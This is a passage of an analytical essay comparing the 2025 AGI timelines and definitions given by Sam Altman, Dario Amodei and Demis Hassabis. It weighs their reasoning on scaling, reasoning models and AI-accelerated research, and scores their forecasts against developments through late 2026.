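# Frontier lab leaders' 2025 forecasts of imminent AGI and their pictures of what comes after

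## Who made these forecasts, and what did they mean by AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all mental abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind head three frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. During 2025 they forecast that someone would build such a system within roughly one to ten years and that a far richer and healthier world could follow. The three meant different things by AGI, and Amodei avoids the term, so comparing their dates requires first comparing their definitions.

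### The three leaders

Altman co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation in December 2015 with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. It became widely known through ChatGPT. The board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he soon returned. He was still chief executive in September 2026, when he spoke about the strain of the job in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

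Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and was OpenAI's vice president of research. In 2021 he and his sister Daniela, who had also worked at OpenAI, co-founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. He is its chief executive.

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. He ran Google DeepMind throughout 2025. In August 2026 he passed its daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while continuing to lead the drug-discovery firm Isomorphic Labs. According to the messages to staff that he and Pichai published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he made the change because he felt AGI was "close at hand" and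 wanted time to influence what came next.

Outsiders had reasons to listen to these men. They saw models before the public did, and Amodei based part of his forecast in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (early 2026) on how Anthropic's models for the next few months were progressing. They also directed very large sums, with Microsoft having invested over $13 billion in OpenAI by January 2025, according to TIME. Hassabis worked inside one of the few companies with enough computing power to attempt AGI. Governments dealt with them directly. Perrigo (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that Google was by then selling DeepMind's technology to the US military, among others, although Hassabis had once obtained a pledge that it would not.

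The same position gave them an interest in being believed, since a company that needs billions from investors benefits when investors think AGI is near. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei conceded that AI companies talking up the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists". Hassabis told Perrigo that others had watered down the definition of AGI, and named fundraising as one possible motive. Readers in 2025 could not inspect the unreleased models, so they had no good way to tell inside knowledge from salesmanship.

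### The main texts

Most of what the three leaders said in 2025 goes back to four essays and a few interviews.

- *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Amodei described what powerful AI might do for health, neuroscience, poverty, government and work in the five to ten years after its arrival. Much of what people quoted from him in 2025 came from here.
- *Reflections* (January 2025). Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and that the company was turning its attention to superintelligence.
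- *Three Observations* (February 2025). Altman set out the economics of AI progress and what it might mean for workers.
- *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, argued that the takeoff had already begun and sketched life in the 2030s.
- Interviews with Hassabis, who wrote no comparable essay that year. The most useful on definitions are those by Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, in January 2025 and by Perrigo for TIME in April.

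### Competing definitions

The term AGI is older than any of the three companies. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on automated weapons and the risks of technology, but almost nobody noticed. A few years later, a group of researchers wanted a book title that distinguished their goal, machines with general ability, from the spam filters and chess programs that people then called AI. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology and business site Huxiu, recounts this history. The term did not come with an agreed test for whether a machine had general intelligence.

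OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition and still be hopeless at the remaining work and at anything without economic value. The definition does not exclude physical work, so a strict reader could require machines that lay bricks and nurse patients, while a looser reader would accept machines that do only office work.

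OpenAI has also used less demanding definitions. Its 2024 web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. By that description, a system only has to match people rather than outperform them, and in many fields rather than in most valuable work. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once AGI arrived. TIME reported that the undisclosed threshold for AGI was a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

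Hassabis has kept to a single definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and described this to Kantrowitz as a "consistent view". A system that lacked even one of those capabilities would not qualify. His favourite test is whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. He told Perrigo he was fairly sure that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, but that would not satisfy him, because a scientist also has to think of questions worth asking. Hardly any human could pass the Einstein test, so Hassabis is evidently measuring machines against the best human minds, whereas the charter doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform.

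Hassabis's disagreement with Altman became public in early 2026. When an interviewer from Big Technology relayed Altman's wish that everyone could agree AGI had already "whooshed by", Hassabis answered "absolutely not" and said that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term.

Amodei finds the term "AGI" imprecise and burdened with science-fiction associations. He prefers "powerful AI", by which he means, in brief, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Unlike OpenAI's and Hassabis's definitions, his includes the number of copies and their speed, so a single brilliant machine would not qualify. Powerful AI does not need a body, as long as it can direct people and equipment through a computer.

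### One machine, several verdicts

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the press briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, and he replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract with Microsoft and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as proof that AGI had become a marketing term. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported Brockman's remarks as a claim that the model qualifies as AGI.

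According to Huxiu, Astra can work for days by itself on tasks that span several occupations. It has produced mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In an unfamiliar environment, it invents its own notation and gets by more efficiently than the median person. But the time it can work independently drops from about 12 hours at a 50% success rate to 70 minutes at 80%. Its scores on the same problems vary by up to 37 percentage points depending on the interface. It also discards the notation it invents, so it can't build on it in the next task.

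Astra has a strong case for being AGI under the wording of *Three Observations*, because it handles hard problems at human level in many fields. The charter's definition is a closer call, because it depends on how reliable a worker has to be before it "outperforms" a person. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) found no public evidence that Astra is superior at most economically valuable work and called it "proto-AGI". Astra fails Hassabis's definition because it can't keep what it has worked out and use it again the following week, as people can. The result is mixed under Amodei's definition. Astra can produce the proofs and do multi-day tasks, but its work becomes unreliable after 70 minutes, so few managers would leave it to work alone for weeks.

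People who define AGI differently can agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Their dispute is therefore not evidence that AGI has yet to arrive, although Huxiu concludes that it is, arguing that actually reaching AGI would end the disagreement.

The forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined. In early 2025 Altman expected AGI before the end of Donald Trump's presidential term, while Hassabis thought it might be five to ten years off. When Perrigo raised the shorter forecasts, Hassabis began by saying that it depended partly on the definition. If one system meets Altman's looser definition in 2026 and another meets Hassabis's in 2033, both men will have been right. But definitions don't explain the whole gap. Amodei's "powerful AI" is in most respects a harder target than AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, yet he thought it could come as early as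 2026, so he and Hassabis also disagreed about the pace of progress.

### Other terms in the debate

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person or organisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea in a 2014 book, where he defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Altman treats AGI as an early step towards superintelligence. In December 2024 he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with a long continuation afterwards towards superintelligence. This fits his looser definition of AGI, since a less capable system can be built sooner and needs to change less when it arrives.

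Scaling laws are the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each further step of the same size then requires multiplying resources by the same factor, so if one step takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so this rule is less precise than it looks. Amodei, whose co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, accepts that the trend may not continue.

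Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. In June 2025 Altman wrote that researchers were already using AI to build better AI. He called this a "larval version" of the process because the systems were not yet rewriting themselves without help. Amodei gave the idea only a footnote in 2024, saying the loop would probably occur but would have less effect than people imagine, because experiments, hardware and institutions would still take time. In early 2026 he wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor on its own. Amodei's two statements are compatible, because the footnote is mainly about the speed of science outside AI and the later passage is about AI itself.

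Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman used the word more broadly to mean guaranteeing that AI systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is social media feeds, which serve people's short-term urge to scroll at the expense of what they would prefer on reflection. An AI that perfectly obeyed one company's executives would be aligned in the usual sense, but not in Altman's if nobody else wanted what those executives wanted.

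Human agency, people's ability to shape outcomes, has several meanings in these texts. Economic agency is the power to earn and to bargain, which Altman had in mind when he warned in *Three Observations* that the balance between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". Personal agency is control over one's own life, and Altman promises much more of it in the same essay, where he calls AGI the biggest lever ever on human willfulness. Political agency is a say in collective decisions, and Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI alone. A person could gain one kind of agency and lose another. For example, someone with a government income and a highly capable AI assistant might control their own life but have nothing left to bargain with. Perrigo suggested to Hassabis that this loss of bargaining power would matter for politics too,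 because citizens had won democracy partly through their power to withhold labour, and Hassabis replied, "Maybe."

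## When did each leader expect AGI, and on what grounds?

In 2025, Amodei gave the earliest dates, several times naming 2026 or 2027 for powerful AI. Altman expected AGI before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. Hassabis put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%, and more often spoke of five to ten years. These ranges overlap, since Amodei allowed that it might take until 2030, and Hassabis told Perrigo that he would not be surprised if it took less than five years. The three disagreed more about what was still needed to reach AGI. Altman and Amodei thought that developers mostly had to continue what they were doing, whereas Hassabis thought they might need one or two new discoveries.

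### The forecasts and their wording

Altman wrote down most of his forecasts himself. His post *Reflections* (Altman, 2025), published on 5 January 2025, gave no date for AGI, as VentureBeat (2025) pointed out, but in an interview that month he forecast it within Trump's term. Two weeks after the post, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, he told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold, according to Fortune (2025). He gave two dated goals for automating AI research in a livestream on 28 October 2025, which TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* and Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quote.

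In January 2025, Amodei gave 2026 or 2027 as his forecast, both at Davos and in an essay on export controls listed on Lockwood's website of AGI predictions. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, Anthropic published a statement in which he complained that governments were moving too slowly and gave dates for the advances he expected. Anthropic (2025) gave similar dates on 6 March in a submission to the White House on its planned AI Action Plan, and summarised the submission on its own website. Amodei made his two forecasts about work at the Council on Foreign Relations in March and to Axios in May. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) repeated the Axios forecast.

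Hassabis gave his forecasts mostly in answer to interviewers' questions. Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025) reported in January that Hassabis expected no lab to reach AGI that year. The Decoder relayed remarks he made at DeepMind's London office in March. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July, has his fullest reasoning.

Quotation marks in the table enclose exact words; the other entries are paraphrases.

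| Date | Speaker and source | Forecast | Stated confidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | "there are also ways it could take much longer" | Too vague: no latest date |
| 5 January 2025 | Altman, *Reflections* | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | "may" | Forecast, loosely worded |
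| January 2025 | Altman, relayed by Perrigo | AGI during Trump's presidency | Expects it | Forecast |
| January 2025 | Hassabis to Kantrowitz | No lab will reach AGI in 2025 | No hedge | Forecast |
| January 2025 | Amodei, at Davos and in the essay listed by Lockwood | Powerful AI in 2026 or 2027 | Likely, with room for delay | Forecast |
| February 2025 | Amodei, for Anthropic | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | "Possibly", then "almost certainly" | Forecast |
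| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic, to the White House | Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | "could" | Too vague: no latest date |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, on its website | Powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | "we expect" | Forecast |
| March 2025 | Amodei, Council on Foreign Relations | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Expects it | Forecast |
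| March 2025 | Hassabis, relayed by The Decoder | First forms of AGI within five to ten years | Expects it | Forecast |
| April 2025 | Hassabis to Perrigo | "Maybe we're five to 10 years out" | "like a probability distribution" | Forecast |
| May 2025 | Amodei to Axios | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years | "could" | Forecast of a possibility |
| 10 June 2025 | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | "the takeoff has started" | No hedge | Too vague |
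| 10 June 2025 | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | Systems "that can figure out novel insights" in 2026 | "likely" | Forecast, loosely worded |
| 10 June 2025 | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | Robots "that can do tasks in the real world" in 2027 | "may" | Too vague |
| July 2025 | Hassabis to the Lex Fridman Podcast | AGI "by 2030" | "sort of 50% chance" | Forecast |
| 28 October 2025 | Altman, quoted by Engadget | An automated AI research intern by September 2026 | "plausible" | Goal |
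| 28 October 2025 | Altman, quoted by TechRadar | "by March 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher" | "Our goal" | Goal |

Anthropic stated Amodei's date more firmly as it repeated it. In October 2024 he named 2026 as an early possibility and gave no latest date. Five months later, Anthropic's website cited that essay for an expectation that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, but the essay does not contain one. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could" emerge in those years, but said without qualification in the introduction that someone would build it during the current administration. Anthropic also relaxed the definition slightly in the submission, accepting a system that only matches Nobel Prize winners. Amodei's February statement is the fairest one to hold him to, because he gave both an early date and an outer limit.

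### Extrapolating the scaling laws

All three men relied on scaling laws. Amodei argued from them most openly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, in early 2026. He wrote that three years earlier, AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. Now it was making progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the strongest engineers he knew had it do almost all their coding. He saw similar rates of improvement in biology, finance and physics. If the trend continued for a few more years, he argued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything. He thought a decade of steady progress supported this expectation but did not prove it.

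The argument is weakest where it moves from measured skills to "essentially everything". A scaling law predicts how a test score will rise with computing power, so it can't predict progress on an ability that nobody has a good test for, such as choosing a worthwhile research question. Amodei's own claim of predictable gains was limited to the cognitive skills "we are able to measure".

In *Three Observations*, Altman also argued that investment would keep coming. By his logarithmic rule, each equal step up in intelligence might cost ten times as much as the last, so investors will keep paying only if each step is also worth at least ten times as much as the one before. Altman claimed that the value of additional intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that the multiplier keeps growing: it might be five for one step, twenty for the next and a hundred for the one after. Once it passes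 ten, every further step more than pays for itself, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. His forecast depends heavily on this premise, but he offered no figures for it.

He did write that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that the price per token (the small chunk of text by which companies charge) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. His tenfold rule would give a fall of only fifteen- to thirtyfold over that period, so he had picked a flattering example. Lower prices bring in more customers, but they don't by themselves make the next model cheap to train.

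Scaling also needs electricity and buildings. Anthropic told the White House that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and asked for 50 gigawatts of new capacity for the AI industry by that year. In September 2025 Altman described a plan for a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and said it would take years to reach that rate. Forecasts that extrapolate from computing power therefore depend partly on construction permits and finance, on which the heads of AI labs have no special expertise.

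### Reasoning models

At the start of 2025, reasoning models gave the labs a newer reason for confidence. These models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, and OpenAI had just announced that it was testing o3, one of a series of them. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, an automatic check marks each answer, and training makes the approaches that led to correct answers more likely. In a September 2025 post, Altman credited two colleagues, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, with scaling up reinforcement learning when the conventional wisdom was that it didn't scale, and with helping to start the work that led to reasoning models.

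This gave the labs more ways to improve their models with computing power. They could use it for the original training, for reinforcement learning afterwards, or to let the finished model think for longer about each question. Hassabis told Fridman that he saw a lot more room for progress in all three. He wasn't very worried about running out of human-written data, because good simulations could generate more data, provided that it resembled the real data.

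Reasoning models also help explain what Altman meant by knowing how to build AGI. In a late-2024 interview with Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he said that "we basically know what to go do" and that part of it involved using current models in creative ways, according to Lockwood. In June 2025 he wrote that the least likely part of the work was over. On this view, the remaining obstacles are engineering and money, and a company can schedule engineering but not a discovery. Altman's date depends on this view being right. If AGI needs another idea as important as the ones behind o3, OpenAI did not know how to build it in January 2025, however capable its next models turned out to be.

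Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly. Software can run a program's tests or check each line of a formal proof, but nobody has an equivalent check for a business strategy or for a physics theory that can't be tested without a new instrument. Progress in 2025 was fastest in coding and mathematics, so forecasters who extrapolated from those two subjects were relying on the most favourable cases.

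### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei's dates depend most on recursive self-improvement. In a discussion with Hassabis at Davos in January 2026, he said he had expected this loop to start with models that were good at coding and AI research. His March 2025 forecast about code was therefore a step in the argument for 2026 or 2027, because the loop could not have started if AI had remained poor at programming. By January 2026 he thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish.

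Progress does not speed up in proportion to the share of code that AI writes. Suppose writing code takes half the time needed to develop a new model, and AI reduces that half to nothing. Development is then twice as fast, and further improvements in coding cannot make it faster. The other half might be spent waiting for chips or for a training run to finish. At Davos, Amodei named both as things AI could not readily accelerate, and said they left a lot of uncertainty about how fast the loop would close. He still found it very hard to see how powerful AI could take longer than a few years.

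Altman relied on the same idea in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that scientists were already telling OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and that progress would look quite different if AI could compress ten years of research into one year or one month. He gave no estimate there of how likely such a speedup was. In October 2025, he and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set target dates for automating research. According to The Decoder, Pachocki wanted a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026, which would speed up human researchers, and by March 2028 a fully autonomous one that could run its own projects.

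When a viewer of that livestream asked when AGI would arrive, Altman answered with the March 2028 goal. He said the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded" and that he would rather define an automated researcher than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. This was sensible, since people can at least observe what a research system does. It also meant that by the end of 2025 he was giving a target for one kind of work instead of a date for AGI.

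In April 2025 Hassabis told Perrigo that coding assistants would be very good by the following year, and that an automated researcher able to contribute meaningfully to AI research was a few years away. In July he explained to Fridman why he doubted that existing systems could improve themselves without human help. His example was AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and automatic tests select the best versions. It made steady small improvements when given a precise aim, such as multiplying matrices faster, but it could not act on an instruction as open as "make a better version of yourself".

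### What Hassabis thought was missing

Under Hassabis's definition of AGI, one missing ability was enough to delay his predicted date. In January 2025 he listed reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a distant goal into smaller goals and those into steps, among the gaps. In a later interview, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he said AGI still needed continual learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency. Reasoning was not on the list as The Decoder reported it, perhaps because new models had filled much of that gap.

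Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training. Developers normally fix a model's internal settings before they release it. The model can take notes during a task and read them later, but it doesn't become more skilled by doing the task, as a new employee does over a month in a job. Consistency is a separate problem. Hassabis described existing systems to Fridman as a "jagged intelligence", excellent at some things and badly flawed at others, so a user who gets a brilliant answer can't safely assume the next one will be sound.

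The gap Hassabis talked about most was original discovery. He distinguished steady improvement along a known path from a leap to a new one. His example of a leap was the Transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that modern language models use. He asked whether an AI system could have invented it at the time, and thought that no system had unequivocally shown leaps of that size.

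He proposed testing a system on tens of thousands of mental tasks that people can do, and giving a few hundred of the world's leading experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw in it. He would also want the system to manage several one-off achievements in different fields, such as inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. These tests are demanding but reasonably clear, and a company could not easily pass the experts' test by choosing favourable examples.

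Hassabis's estimate goes back to 2010, when his co-founder Legg predicted that AGI would take about twenty years. Hassabis has since described the field as "pretty much on track" for that. The forecast deserves some credit for still looking reasonable after fifteen years, but loyalty could also explain why Hassabis has kept to it. He did not explain how Legg's original reasoning applied to a technology that neither man could have foreseen in detail. By May 2026 he still expected AGI around 2030 but thought 2029 was possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

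### Where Amodei and Hassabis disagree

Hassabis told Fridman that it was "kind of 50/50" whether AGI needed new ideas or whether scaling existing methods would be enough. He also gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. These two estimates are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI by 2030 is 80% likely if scaling is enough and 20% likely if it isn't. Even odds on scaling then give an overall chance of 50%. Someone who accepted those numbers and then became sure that scaling was enough would move to 80%. That is still less confident than Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030", so Amodei needs a further reason, and he offers the research loop.

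At Davos in 2026, Hassabis and Amodei argued about whether the loop would generalise. Hassabis said that coding and mathematics were easier to automate because people could verify the results. In natural science, testing a prediction may require making a chemical compound, which takes time. He said that coming up with the question or the theory was harder still, and he thought one or two ingredients might be missing there. He also doubted whether the loop could close without a person in it. Amodei did not deny that experiments are slow, which he had stressed himself in 2024, but he argued that code and research would speed up first and then speed up the rest.

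Hassabis is right that success at coding is weak evidence about subjects without quick checks. This weakens Amodei's forecast less than it might seem to, because much of AI research does have quick checks. A researcher can change a training method, train a small model and see whether its scores rise. If AI can do that many thousands of times, it may find the missing ingredients without anyone knowing in advance what they are. Fridman similarly suggested that a long series of small improvements might be enough. Hassabis agreed that this was conceivable but said it was an open question whether one or two big breakthroughs were also needed. The main question is whether small, testable improvements lead to new ideas or only make the old ones more efficient, and neither Amodei nor Hassabis had evidence in 2025 that settled it.

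Each man's theory suits his own company. Anthropic concentrated on coding, as Hassabis observed to Perrigo, and Amodei expected coding to lead to everything else. Hassabis told Fridman that Google's research groups had produced perhaps 80% to 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, and that he quite liked it when progress got harder, because research would then matter more than engineering. But he did act on his uncertainty, putting about half of Google DeepMind's resources into new ideas and the rest into scaling. He also conceded to Perrigo that language models had gone further without knowledge of the physical world than he might have expected, which gives some reason to doubt him when he identifies gaps that only research can fill.

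### Which statements can be scored?

Hassabis's forecast that no lab would reach AGI during 2025 is the easiest to score, because he had a fixed definition and a fixed deadline. Amodei's forecast about code also has a number and a deadline, but the result depends on whose code one counts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, but that figure doesn't cover programmers worldwide. Amodei's outer limit of 2030 for powerful AI is also testable, because powerful AI could fail to arrive by then.

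Hassabis's single 50% estimate is harder to judge, because AGI arriving in 2029 or 2032 would not settle whether he was right. Only a long series of such estimates would show whether events he gives a 50% chance happen about half the time. Burleigh reported that Hassabis told WIRED in June 2025 that space travel on a grand scale would "begin to happen in 2030". That forecast is even less useful, because he made it conditional on everything going well and almost any rocket launch might count as a beginning.

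Several statements were only about what could happen. Burleigh reported that Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs included an unemployment rate of 10% to 20%. Statisticians measure unemployment every month, but Amodei said only that this could happen, so low unemployment in 2030 would make his warning look exaggerated without strictly refuting it. Altman's forecast that agents might "materially change the output of companies" in 2025 has the same hedge and doesn't specify how to measure output. The "novel insights" he forecast for 2026 could range from a new lemma to a new theory of gravity. No observation would count against the claim that the takeoff had started.

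The October 2025 dates are company goals. Altman said after the livestream that OpenAI might fail completely to meet them, and missing an ambitious goal would not necessarily mean the company had forecast badly. But he had also called the intern date "plausible", and The Information reported both dates as Pachocki's prediction of what OpenAI would have. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first goal, it described the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the target, defined it and judged the result. Outsiders will need its definition of a "true automated AI researcher" before the March 2028 deadline if they want to score that goal.

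## How have the forecasts fared by December 2026?

The three leaders forecast AI's capabilities more accurately than how quickly people would use them. By December 2026 AI had settled several famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, which more than satisfies Altman's forecast of "novel insights". Agents became useful workers about a year later than Altman had suggested. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code came true at Anthropic but not everywhere. Hassabis correctly forecast that no lab would reach AGI in 2025, and the other AGI forecasts are still unresolved.

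| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: no lab will reach AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | Met | No system had all human mental abilities |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed; met late at Anthropic | Even in mid-2026 Amodei claimed only "most" code at AI companies |
| Altman: agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Met late | Agents failed almost all freelance projects in 2025, but far fewer in 2026 |
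| Hassabis: coding assistants will be very good | 2026 | Met | AI writes most code at the leading labs |
| Altman and Pachocki: an AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure | Agents do well-defined tasks, often with human help |
| Altman: systems with novel insights | End of 2026 | Met | Proofs of long-standing conjectures |
| Hassabis: AI will soon solve a Millennium Prize problem | None | Met | The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
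| Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open, but probably a miss | Amodei has since given a later date |
| Altman: robots doing real-world tasks | End of 2027 | Unscorable | He set no threshold |
| OpenAI: a true automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open | People still choose the research |
| Altman: AGI in Trump's term | January 2029 | Open | OpenAI has made no formal declaration |
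| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2030 | Open | Deadline far off |
| Amodei: powerful AI almost certainly by 2030 | End of 2030 | Open | Deadline far off |
| Hassabis: AGI in five to ten years, with a 50% chance by 2030 | 2030 to 2035 | Open | Deadline far off |
| Altman: the takeoff has started | None | Unscorable | No observation could refute it |

### Agents in the workforce

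*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is the most direct test of whether AI agents can do paid work. It uses real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, so agents could not replace competent freelancers on such projects.

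Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both an earlier Claude model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a very fast rise, but a client who hands over a project is still more likely than not to get back worse work than a professional would have delivered. The index also consists of self-contained projects, which suit agents better than a job in which colleagues keep changing what they want.

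OpenAI's own staff adopted agents late too. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and the agents' total running time overtook human working time only in June. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If agents had barely changed a typical researcher's routine at the company that makes them by the start of 2026, they probably did not change the output of many other companies in 2025.

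The 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out. An agent that spends a whole day on something a person would finish in an hour still adds a full day to the count.

### Who writes the code

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by that September. At Anthropic, this happened at most a few months late, since Axios reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90% of the programming for the company's products. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said Claude had written over 90% of all its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The later figure is stronger evidence because it covers the whole company and because companies can face penalties for misleading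 investors in securities filings.

No comparable count exists for the world's programmers, but in June 2026, fifteen months after the forecast, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was "writing most of the code at major AI companies". That is a lower share than he had forecast, and it covers only a small and unusually enthusiastic group of companies. The forecast therefore failed if it meant all code, which is how most people who heard it would have understood it.

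The forecast mattered mainly as a step towards recursive self-improvement, and on that point Amodei has better evidence. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This supports Amodei's September claim, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer.

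Progress has sped up far less than coding. According to Anthropic's filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Progress became only roughly twice as fast, although that figure uses a different baseline. OpenAI expects similar bottlenecks in its own research, from the tasks that are hardest to automate and from limited computing power.

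### New mathematics

Altman's forecast that systems would produce novel insights in 2026 was almost too easy to meet. OpenAI published case studies in November 2025 in which GPT-5 helped researchers find new proofs of unsolved propositions, so a small new theorem in 2026 would have added little. The events of autumn 2026 would satisfy a much stricter reading of the forecast.

On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very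 little memory. In November, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample that its model Claude had found to a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the result.

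These results count against one of Hassabis's reasons for caution. In 2025 he doubted that any AI had made an unequivocal leap, and Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof sounds like a leap. The results don't show that AI can meet his other requirement, coming up with questions worth asking, because people had posed all of these problems long before. Human work also contributed more to some results than the announcements suggested. In October, OpenAI proved that the quantum theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined. In Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), an outside committee accepted the proof but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind it.

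Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reported that Altman told customers before Astra's launch that he expected it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". About a month later, OpenAI's systems did so in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where answers are easiest to check. For the experimental sciences, Altman was still making predictions on 2 December, when he said the next class of models would be able to discover new science, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

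### The research intern

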